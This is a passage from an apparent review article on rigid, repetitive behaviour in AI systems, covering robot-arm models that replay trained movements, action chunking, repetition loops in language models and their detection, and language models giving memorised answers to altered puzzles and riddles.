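Singh and Kanjilal work for ragento.ai, which developed RageVLA, so they were evaluating their own company's model. They trained each version only once, tested it only in simulation, and did not measure the effects of the rearranged scenes and the position list separately. The object-finding component learned from the simulator's labels and recognises only LIBERO's objects, so the model would need a new one to work in a real kitchen.

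Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that varied layouts help by themselves. They gave pi-0.5 additional demonstrations in which the scene was mirrored or shifted, so the same instruction required a different movement. These demonstrations, along with a change in training that presented each original and its counterpart together, raised average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. They then tried the method on a real arm, collecting demonstrations in different layouts while keeping the total at 400. Success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.

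The first attempt, which mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, failed. Mirroring changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks dropped from 94% to 24%, presumably because the network could no longer rely on the instruction alone and had no clear visual cue to use instead.

### Models that reason before each move

Another approach is to train a general reasoning model to control the arm. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In each round, the model receives camera images, reasons in text and specifies the gripper's next position. It learned by trial and error, without demonstrations, and was rewarded only for completing the task.

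Training on LIBERO raised the success rate of Tang and colleagues' model on that benchmark from 1.6% to 74.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no such training, scored 80.6% when it reasoned for as long as possible. Pi-0.5 scored 96.9%, well above both. But Tang and colleagues' model still succeeded in 57.4% of trials when they changed the task and 57.5% when they swapped the objects. With swapped objects, pi-0.5 succeeded in 20.8%.

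The reasoning model had trained in the same narrow range of scenes as pi-0.5, so repetitive training doesn't always produce an arm that reaches for an object's old location. Tang and colleagues suggest that their model kept its general ability to read instructions and scenes, and that the rewards taught it to act on what it read. The two systems differ in their starting model, training method and use of reasoning, so the comparison can't show which of these matters most. Reasoning is necessary for the high score, because the model's success on LIBERO fell to 21.9% with the shortest reasoning setting. But reasoning is also slow, and each move took about 4.3 seconds even on a very fast chip.

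Singh and Kanjilal describe another alternative, ASPIRE, in which a language model writes and debugs a separate program for each task. With the strongest language model, ASPIRE nearly always succeeded when positions and tasks changed, but each program took about an hour to write and cost $12 to $18.

### When the score misleads

A model's headline score on LIBERO-PRO is its average over all five kinds of change. Changing an object's colour or rewording the instruction leaves the old movement correct, so a model that replays its training does well on both. If it also ignores the surroundings, it passes three of the five kinds and scores 60% without ever adapting. Singh and Kanjilal separate the changes that require a new movement from two that don't:

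| Model | Average of all changes | Look and wording | Position and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 52% | 95% | 0% |
| pi-0.5 | 53% | 96% | 11% |
| RageVLA | 72% | 83% | 55% |

OpenVLA and pi-0.5 do equally well on the overall average, but only one of them ever succeeded when the movement had to change. RageVLA copes worse than both with a new appearance or wording, probably because its training never varied the objects' colours or textures.

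The other problem is that the arm may never have received the new instruction. In the changed-task test, LIBERO-PRO writes the new instruction and goal inside the task file but keeps the old file name. The usual software takes the instruction from the file name, so it gives the model the old instruction but checks for the new goal. A model that followed instructions perfectly would therefore score close to zero.

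On the public leaderboard, pi-0.5 scores 1% on changed tasks. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent re-evaluation, posted in an online discussion of the benchmark's code. In it, the same model scored 4% when given the instruction from the file name and 26% when given the instruction inside the file. Singh and Kanjilal did not repeat this test and could not establish which instruction each leaderboard entry had used. But Zhang and colleagues' own measurement supports the higher figure. In their tests, pi-0.5 completed 29.6% of changed tasks in the Spatial, Object and Goal groups, close to the re-evaluation's average of 28% for those groups.

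The correction reduces RageVLA's advantage on changed tasks from 52% against 1% to 52% against 26%, and puts it slightly behind pi-0.5 on the Goal and Spatial groups. It would also raise pi-0.5's 11% in the table to about 23%. Tang and colleagues compare their model's 57.4% with 0.75% for pi-0.5, which they calculated from Zhou and colleagues' results, so that gap is probably too large as well. The swapped-object results don't have this problem because the instruction stays the same.

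Pi-0.5 fails most of the changed tasks even with the right instruction. But an experimenter who changes an instruction needs to confirm that the agent received it, just as one who devalues a food needs to confirm that the rat dislikes it.

Success rates also don't distinguish reaching for the wrong place from fumbling at the right one. In the Spatial tasks with swapped positions, a small model called SmolVLA first closed its gripper on the requested object in 89% of trials but completed no trials. Recording both the first grasp and the final result avoids mistaking clumsiness for a routine.

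### Why acting in blocks can help

Nearly all of these arms act open-loop for short stretches. The network predicts a block of actions from one observation, and the arm carries out some or all of them before the network receives a new observation. Engineers call this action chunking. The blocks are too short to explain the misdirected reaches. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, pi-0.5 received a new observation after every five actions, so it could have changed course many times on the way to an object.

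An arm that carries out actions in blocks, without checking new camera frames in between, reacts more slowly than one that checks before every action, but it often has a higher success rate. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, attribute this to the habits of human demonstrators combined with networks that receive only the last one or two frames. People pause, or line up a part several times before inserting it. Suppose a demonstrator always waits 20 frames before grasping. In 19 of those frames, the next action is to keep waiting. A network that can't tell how long the arm has waited, and always picks the most common next action, will keep it waiting forever. If the network predicts 25 actions at once, the block includes the grasp, so the arm doesn't get stuck.

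Zeng and colleagues saw such loops in a simulated furniture task, where the arm has to pick up a table leg and screw it in. When the arm carried out only short blocks of actions between observations, it kept lining up the leg without ever inserting it. To test their explanation, they replaced the human demonstrator with a program whose actions depended only on information the network also had. Making a new observation before every action then worked best. When they added pauses and repeated alignments of varying length to the program, longer blocks worked better again.

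If the network's short memory is the problem, a longer memory should remove the need for blocks. Zeng and colleagues tested this on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. They measured each success rate over 20 trials.

| Task | Frames the network sees | Blocks of 2 actions | Blocks of 4 | Blocks of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
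| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

With so few trials, each figure is uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points, but the pattern is the same in both tasks and in four simulated ones. The best arms had a longer memory and took new observations often, which makes sense for a task where the arm must stop tipping as soon as one pill falls out.

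An older explanation is that errors accumulate. Each new decision can take the arm slightly further from anything in the demonstrations, and blocks of actions reduce the number of decisions. Zeng and colleagues found that this mattered with only 100 demonstrations, when blocks of four actions worked best even with the program that had no hidden habits. With 200 or more demonstrations, the effect was small.

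Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, question whether the arm has to commit to a block of actions. They had a network choose one action at a time, but from an observation several steps old. On 90 LIBERO tasks, this worked at least as well as acting in blocks. One reason may be that people react with a delay, since the demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier. In other tasks a fixed delay wasn't enough, but varying the delay at random worked as well as acting in blocks. Lazzati and colleagues think that combining predictions from observations of different ages makes the arm more reliable, much as averaging several forecasts makes a prediction more reliable.

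Neither account fully explains the results from Park and Levine's simulated arm. When the arm looked before every action, it failed almost every time, even with unlimited demonstrations. Random delays helped a lot but worked less well than blocks of 25 actions. Making the demonstrating program replan at every step, which removes its hidden habits, narrowed the gap without closing it.

The two groups also got different results with memory, which helped Zeng and colleagues' arms and hurt Park and Levine's. In some tasks, Zeng and colleagues randomly withheld information about the latest frames during training, so that the network had to learn to use the older ones. This may have helped, but a longer memory worked without it in two simulated tasks.

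## Language models that repeat the same text without end

Google's Gemma 4 language models can get stuck repeating text when asked for a long list, much as a robot arm can keep waiting because its last few frames show it waiting. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the smallest model was asked to name the 88 constellations. Its first 47 entries were mostly correct, and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". With ordinary settings, this request led to repetition in 7 of 8 attempts.

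### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it reads all the text so far, including its own output, and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A separate rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has adjusted them:

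adjusted probability = p^(1/T) ÷ the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens

Suppose there are only two candidates, "oranges" with probability 0.8 and "apples" with 0.2. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "oranges" rises to 0.94, and at 2 it falls to 0.67. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, so researchers often call greedy decoding "temperature 0". The agent's policy includes both the network and the selection rule, and the same network may loop under one rule but not another.

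### How repetition feeds itself

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They had GPT-2, then a leading model, continue a story about unicorns. When they searched for the most probable continuation, the model wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they sampled from all possible tokens, it did not repeat itself but wrote nonsense. They also found that the model assigns a phrase a higher probability each time the text repeats it. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, even random ones.

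Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this self-reinforcement more closely. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They repeated each sentence up to 100 times, using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of randomly chosen words. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, and further copies raised it almost steadily until it reached a ceiling. The probability rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, which greedy decoding tends to produce.

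An example with invented numbers shows how a model can get stuck repeating a sentence. "I love oranges." has four tokens, counting the full stop, and for simplicity we assume that all four have the same probability.

| Copies already written | Probability of each repeating token | Probability of another full copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 96% |
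| 5 | 0.999 | 99.6% |

Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that the chance that a loop survives is the product of these last figures. A model that samples has only a 4% chance of getting from one copy to six, so it usually escapes early. If it reaches four copies, it has a 96% chance of writing two more. With greedy decoding it never escapes, because the repeating token is the most probable one from the first row onwards.

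Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed as a remedy for nonsensical text, can also keep a model from leaving a loop. It keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a combined probability of, say, 0.9, and discards the rest. From the third row of the table onward, the repeating token reaches 0.9 alone, so the model can draw only that token. Chen and Wang call this a lock. They fed eleven open models sentences and other short texts, each repeated up to 200 times. With a threshold of 0.9, between 71 and 100% of the texts had locked by the end, depending on the model, while none locked without the cut-off.

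Models learn to repeat sentences even though people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. It happens in only 0.02% of cases in the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used for training. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that loops correlate strongly with repetition of any kind in the training data. Loops became much rarer when the researchers kept the model from attending to repeated words during training.

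Other researchers train models directly against repetition. Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training, which penalises a model for giving high probability to tokens it has already used. Xu and colleagues objected that this also discourages useful repetition, such as repeating a person's name. They instead trained their model on artificially repeated sentences and penalised it unless it gave each copy a lower probability than the last. This reduced loops without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

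### Loops in reasoning models

Larger models and better training data had made loops less common, but reasoning models brought them back because they write out long chains of reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

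All nine models looped at temperature 0, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more. At temperature 0, the looping rates for three Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses were 76% with 1.5 billion parameters, 49% with 7 billion and 37% with 32 billion.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's responses. QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its responses, while its students OpenThinker3-7B and OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 10% and 30%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. Looping was also more common on harder problems, with the smaller student looping on 51% of the hardest and 13% of the easiest.

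The Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. A model can loop even when it isn't stuck on a problem, since these models often found the answer, wrote that they would now present it, and then repeated that statement without end.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced 700 tasks likely to cause loops, such as calculating square roots to hundreds of digits or analysing paradoxes. The paper reports no significant relationship between looping and either model size or distillation, but in its results for the DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models, the looping rate falls from 62% to 56% to 50% as the models get larger. In the Qwen3 family, the rate stays close to 30% at every size. Size therefore seems to help in some families, but training matters at least as much, because another distilled model with only 8 billion parameters looped on 15% of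 the tasks.

Among the commercial models in that study, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. With reasoning switched on, each looped on about 5% of the tasks, and neither looped on the contest problems from 2025. Both have since had several successors. How often open models loop depends heavily on the type of request. Chen and Wang tested models at their developers' recommended settings. Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of its responses to requests for prose and 21% of its responses to requests for tables, lists and other structured output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%.

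### A hard step and an easy way back

To find out how errors in learning could cause loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task. A start point leads to a junction where five paths branch off, one of which ends at the goal. The network receives a list of all the connections and has to write a walk from start to goal. In the training walks, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect learner using greedy decoding would always move towards the goal.

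Jumping back is easy to learn because the network only has to copy the name of the start point. Moving forward is also easy except at the junction, where the network has to work out which path ends at the goal. If it can't, the best it can do is divide the 0.7 probability of moving forward equally among the five branches, 0.14 each. Jumping back, at 0.3, is then the most probable action, so under greedy decoding the network goes to the junction, returns to the start, and repeats the loop. With only two branches, each would get 0.35 and the network would take one of them.

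The trained networks behaved much like this. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. When the researchers shortened the paths, the network learned to pick the right branch and the loops disappeared, although jumping back was as easy as before.

Pipis and colleagues found a second mechanism that doesn't require a hard step. In another set of training walks, the walker picked a branch at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if it was the wrong one. A perfect learner would give every branch a probability of 0.2 at each visit to the start. The network's probabilities were only slightly off, but the errors persisted, so the branch with the highest probability on one visit usually had the highest on the next. Greedy decoding turned this small difference into a fixed choice. On average, the network entered its most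 visited branch 11.84 times per walk, and it reached the goal only 44% of the time.

The network's second-ranked choice also stayed the same across 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never picked that choice, so copying the previous choice can't be the whole explanation.

Both mechanisms resemble what happened in real responses. In one contest problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the ways to pair up twelve letters, but then kept restating how to put two letters in alphabetical order and made little further progress. In another, it made an arithmetical assumption that led to a contradiction, then started over with the same assumption several times. Both examples were chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured how many real loops fit either mechanism.

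In a further experiment, which connects the task to self-reinforcement, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with one that went back and forth forever. These walks were too rare to affect how the network began a walk, but once it had looped for a while, the probability of jumping back climbed towards 1. Without them, that probability stayed roughly level. Even a little repetition in the training data may therefore be enough to make a loop hard to leave.

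### What a higher temperature repairs

Sampling at temperature 1 gives the network a 70% chance of leaving the junction on each visit, so it soon escapes the loop. But the higher temperature doesn't teach it which branch is right. In a version of the task where the training walks sometimes took a wrong branch and came back, sampling at temperature 1 reached the goal in 72% of cases, with an average length of 67.4 steps. A perfect learner would nearly always succeed and need 24.6 steps.

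Sampling at temperature 1 nearly solved the problem for the second mechanism. The average length was 29.56 steps, against 29.92 for a perfect learner, and the network reached the goal about 99% of the time. Changing the training walks to favour unvisited branches eliminated the loops even under greedy decoding.

Real reasoning models look more like the first case. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. A higher temperature also doesn't always end the loops. Chen and Wang collected 360 structured responses from each model at each temperature, sampling from all tokens. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 reduced the number of responses that looped until they hit the length limit from 40 to 0 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 53 to 24 for Qwen3-4B.

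### Looking for the loop inside the network

A copying mechanism probably explains part of the self-reinforcement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates it with the sequence A B C A B and attributes the prediction that C comes next to two attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text. The first head adds to each token a record of the one before it, so C carries the information that it followed B. The second, an induction head, uses this record to find what came after B last time and makes C more probable. This is useful for names and quotations. In a loop, every new copy presumably gives the induction head another match.

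Identical loops can have different causes, and copying heads are only one of them. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared two prompts that made a small model write exactly the same loop. One was the beginning of an ordinary sentence, after which the model fell into repetition unaided. The other already contained the repeated text twice. Two heads contributed in both cases. After the sentence opening, many heads each added a little to the repetition, whereas after the repeated text a few heads did most of the copying and some reduced it.

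Lazaridis and colleagues tried to remove loops by editing the network. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, reversing the effect of a single neuron ended the loops on the requests they had used to find it. In the largest, they had to switch off 1,062 neurons. Across the four models, the edits reduced the number of loops in 384 new test runs from 46 to 12. Different looping responses led them to different neurons, so the edits don't reveal a general loop circuit. When the two larger models were allowed to write more, they sometimes fell into another pattern, correcting themselves for thousands of tokens about facts they couldn't recall.

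### Counting repeats without false alarms

Under Mahaut and Franzon's definition, a text loops with cycle length n if, from some point on, every token is the same as the one n places later. "I love oranges." repeated forever has a cycle length of 4. Real outputs end, so a detector has to set a minimum number of repeats as well as a cycle length, and both choices affect the result. The table shows the share of responses in Pipis and colleagues' data that would count as looping at temperature 0 under three rules.

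| Model | 10 tokens, 10 times | 30 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 64% | 37% | 22% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 84% | 30% | 27% |
| QwQ-32B | 49% | 4% | 3% |

The researchers read responses that only the loosest rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same long algebraic expression. A song's refrain, a table with many identical cells or the decimal expansion of 1/3 could also cause false alarms.

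Strict matching, by contrast, misses some loops, such as the list of constellations, because "48. Volans" and "49. Volans" aren't identical. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore remove the numbering and look for four identical lines in a row, in addition to exact cycles at the end of the text. When people checked 81 outputs, 88% of those the detector had flagged really were loops, and it had found 82% of all loops. A detector can also measure how much of the text is new. *EMO* (2026) describes a rule that stops a response over 4,000 tokens long once the rate of new tokens has dropped to less than a tenth of its earlier level. On a calibration set, the rule caught 97% of loops without a false alarm, but it may do worse on other text.

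A model can also cycle through the same ideas without repeating its wording. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the network's internal activity and found that the reasoning often cycled through the same few groups before the text began to repeat. A detector based on this activity predicted 64 to 76% of loops, typically about 40 sentences ahead, but it also flagged 24 to 34% of normal responses. Checking a calculation twice also involves returning to the same ideas, and such a detector can't easily distinguish a worthwhile second check from an unnecessary one.

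How early a detector catches a loop should be measured separately from whether it catches it. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that checking whether a response reached the length limit identifies loops almost perfectly, but only after the whole response has been wasted. They trained detectors on the internal activity of three models and allowed false alarms on about 5% of normal responses. For two of the models, the simplest detectors first raised an alarm before the loop began in 66% and 59% of cases, compared with 25% and 34% for random alarms. For the third, most alarms came too late.

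False alarms do the most damage when software acts on them automatically. Many programs, for example, lower the probability of tokens that the model has already used. When Lazaridis and colleagues set this penalty high, a Gemma model writing code replaced a correct command with one that doesn't exist, because it had already used the correct one. Chen and Wang tested a more selective penalty that targets repeated sequences, and found that it cut the model's success rate when asked to repeat text word for word from above 90% to about 10%.

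### Editing the recent text

The goose's egg-rolling is a fixed action pattern that continues even if the egg is removed, whereas a text loop depends heavily on its input. The model is closed-loop because it processes the text again before generating each token, but most of that text is its own repetition. The goose also stops when she completes the pull, but a text loop has no natural end.

To test what sustains a loop, an experimenter can interrupt it, edit the recent text and let the model continue. The edit could delete all but the first copy of the repeated sentence, or replace the copies with unrelated text of the same length. If the copies sustain the loop, the probability of that sentence should fall back to about what it was before the loop. If an unsolved problem earlier in the text sustains it, the model should soon start looping again. Since any disruption might break the loop,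 the experimenter also needs a control, in which an equally large edit is made elsewhere and the copies are left alone.

Existing experiments come close to this test. Xu and colleagues made the same edit in reverse, adding copies, and found that the probability of repetition rose. Mahaut and Franzon found that top-p sampling became less effective at breaking a loop as they put more copies in the prompt. *LoopGuard* (2026) proposes to break loops by altering the network's stored record of earlier text while it writes. This work suggests that the copies are much of what sustains a loop once it has started.

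Removing the loops may not be enough. Pipis and colleagues cut OpenThinker3-1.5B's response to the letter problem just before its final loop and let the model continue from there. With greedy decoding, it looped again in all five attempts. That is weak evidence by itself, because greedy decoding from the same text should give nearly the same result every time. But when they sampled at temperature 0.7, only 1 of 50 continuations contained an important step towards the solution. The model's teacher, given the same text, avoided the loop and found such a step in 34 of 50.

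At temperature 1, the student found another constellation in 8 of 50 samples. This is a modest check of ability, since it shows that the student could sometimes make progress from that point. The experimenter should therefore record both whether the repetition stops and whether the model does anything useful after the edit. Deleting 41 copies of "Volans" might end the loop, but the model would still have to be able to name another constellation.

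## Language models that give the stock answer to a changed question

In a text loop, a language model repeats what it has just written. It can also repeat something it learned in training, such as the answer to a famous puzzle, when a new question merely resembles that puzzle. Similarly, people sometimes stick with a practised method although a better one is available, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. The classic demonstration is a set of water-jar problems that Abraham Luchins published in 1942.

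### Luchins's water jars

Participants had to measure out a target amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. In one problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. All five practice problems had this solution, B − A − 2C.

Luchins then gave people problems that also had a shorter solution. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18, the practised method works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3), but it is easier to fill the 15-unit and 3-unit jars (15 + 3). Most people who had done the practice problems used the long method, while nearly everyone in a control group that hadn't practised used the short one.

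Using the long method isn't necessarily a mistake, since it gives the right amount and saves looking for another. Luchins therefore included a problem that the long method couldn't solve. For example, if jars A, B and C hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25, B − A − 2C gives 42, while A − C gives the right answer. Only 3 of 98 schoolchildren working under time pressure solved this kind of problem. Without time pressure, 58% failed. But after the warning "Don't be blind", more than half of the practised group used the simplest method on the remaining problems.

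Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tried a similar experiment on three older language models. Some of their sums had a shortcut, such as ignoring the sevens in 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?. Others, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, did not. Practising one kind first didn't change how many steps the models took on the other. But with six problems per condition, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. *MemTrapBench* (2026) describes a more demanding design, with 30 to 40 turns of one complicated strategy before a problem with a much simpler solution.

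A language model may give a stock answer without having practiced it during the conversation, because its training text contains many copies of famous puzzles and their answers. Most researchers therefore start with a famous puzzle and change it.

### Chameleons and football fans

In one well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't. Each meeting removes one chameleon from two of the colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between the numbers of any two colours either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the other two colours must both reach zero, so the difference between them must also be zero. That is possible only if the difference was a multiple of 3 to begin with, and here the differences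 are 2, 2 and 4.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, changed the 13 to 15. Now the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off until all 47 are maroon, so the answer is yes. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered yes, but only after checking that the argument about multiples of 3 didn't rule this out. It never described the simple pairing. This is a little like using the long method with the jars, except that o1's argument is also incomplete, because an outcome can pass the multiples-of-3 test and still be unreachable.

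The researchers made 97 famous puzzles trivial in this way, and all ten models they tested did worse on the changed versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79% to 18%, o1 from 87% to 60%, and its successor o3 from 88% to 74%. On 22 of the 97 changed puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer that followed the original puzzle's solution almost exactly.

These scores alone don't show that the familiar wording caused the failures, because the models may have been unable to solve the changed puzzles at all, however easy they look to people. To check this, Malek and colleagues retold 64 of the changed puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third. If a model solves this version but not the one with chameleons, it can handle the logic, so the familiar wording must have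 caused the failure.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Changed puzzle | Changed puzzle, retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this part of the study did better on the retold puzzles, by 5 to 19 percentage points, but the evidence for any single model is weaker. Each puzzle is worth 1.6 points, so o3 improved by about three puzzles. It also hadn't done worse on the changed puzzles in this subset before they were retold. Retelling recovered only 9 of the 27 points that o1 had lost. The new story may still have resembled the original closely enough to trigger the original solution, or o1 may have found some of these questions hard for other reasons.

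A fuller test would also retell the original puzzles. If new wording makes puzzles easier in general, scores should rise on the originals too. If the familiar wording triggers a memorised answer, retelling should help with the changed puzzles but not with the originals, where the memorised answer is correct. Several retellings would be better than one, because Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues found that accuracy can vary widely between versions of the same simple problem (*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, 2026).

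### Riddles without the trick

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual explanation is that his horse is called Sunday. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is nothing to explain. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made 30 such pairs of genuine and changed riddles. They gave each riddle ten times to nine models, asking for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 people, who each answered three genuine and three changed riddles.

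| | Genuine riddles | Changed riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 81% |
| Average of nine models | 85% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% |

In about 91% of their errors on changed riddles, the models answered as if the original trick were still there. To test whether memorization contributed, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to answer the changed version correctly. But memorizing a riddle doesn't always lead a model to give the stock answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, yet their scores on the changed versions differed by 51 points.

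The comparison with people is less informative than it looks, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, whereas the models knew many of the riddles. The results therefore don't show how people respond to a changed version of a riddle they know well. Luchins's experiments suggest that some people would also get it wrong.

Some changed riddles also have more than one defensible answer. The researchers accepted several alternatives, such as that the cowboy's horse is called Sunday and he left on a Monday. But for a question about when Christmas ends, their answer key lists only December 25, although in the church calendar the season lasts into January. Stricter scoring that accepted no alternatives produced the same overall pattern, so the main result doesn't depend on which alternatives they allowed.

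### Does reasoning help?

Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models with extended reasoning switched off. Two studies from 2025 included models that reasoned before answering, and their results support different conclusions.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles by changing numbers or conditions so that the old answer was no longer correct. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 answered 60% correctly and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, answered 30% correctly. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. Two Google models were closer, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 48%, and Flash solved 18 variants that Pro missed. Each comparison is between different models, so something other than reasoning may explain the gaps.

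Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* by testing some models with reasoning both on and off. Their ReasoningTrap test has 84 changed mathematics problems and 80 changed puzzles. One puzzle is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, where the number of pairs each month follows the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. In the changed version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so there is always one pair. A model with reasoning off got this right, but a reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were *temporarily* infertile, and returned to the Fibonacci sequence.

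A model might also fail because it overlooked the changed condition. To check this, Jang and colleagues had another model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response took the condition into account. The last two columns include only the responses judged to have done so.

| Model | All, reasoning off | All, reasoning on | Condition noticed, off | Condition noticed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
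| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 74% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 70% | 69% |

These figures are for the puzzles. Reasoning made three of the four models considerably worse, even when they had noticed the condition. Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of the reasoning with the solutions to the original and changed problems. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, later paragraphs were increasingly likely to resemble the original solution. A model seems able to start from the right condition and then drift towards the familiar problem.

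Cutting the reasoning short isn't a general remedy. Stopping Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens raised its score on changed contest problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 73% to 29%.

The models that reasoned in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and even the newest ones in *The Riddle Riddle* now have successors, so the percentages are poor estimates for current models. But they do show that turning reasoning on doesn't reliably prevent stock answers and can cause them.

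### Perhaps the question has a misprint

When someone sends a famous puzzle with one number wrong, it can be reasonable to assume that they miscopied it. If, hypothetically, nine in ten people who send an almost correct copy want the answer to the original, a model that always gives the stock answer will satisfy nine in ten of them.

Fascendini and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter whether we call this pattern matching or rational inference, because either way the model doesn't check whether the question contains a trick. That is a good reason to call the response rigid, but it doesn't show that the policy is bad. Likewise, the wasp that kept going back down her burrow was rigid, but that didn't show her policy was bad. A better policy for the model would be to answer the question as written and mention that it differs from the famous one. Experimenters should count such answers separately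 from those that address the famous question without mentioning the change.

Assuming a misprint is also more reasonable for some changes than for others. Someone could easily type 15 chameleons instead of 13, but nobody would write "permanently infertile" by accident. Another puzzle in ReasoningTrap includes an explicit statement that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the task of moving discs between pegs. A model treated that statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

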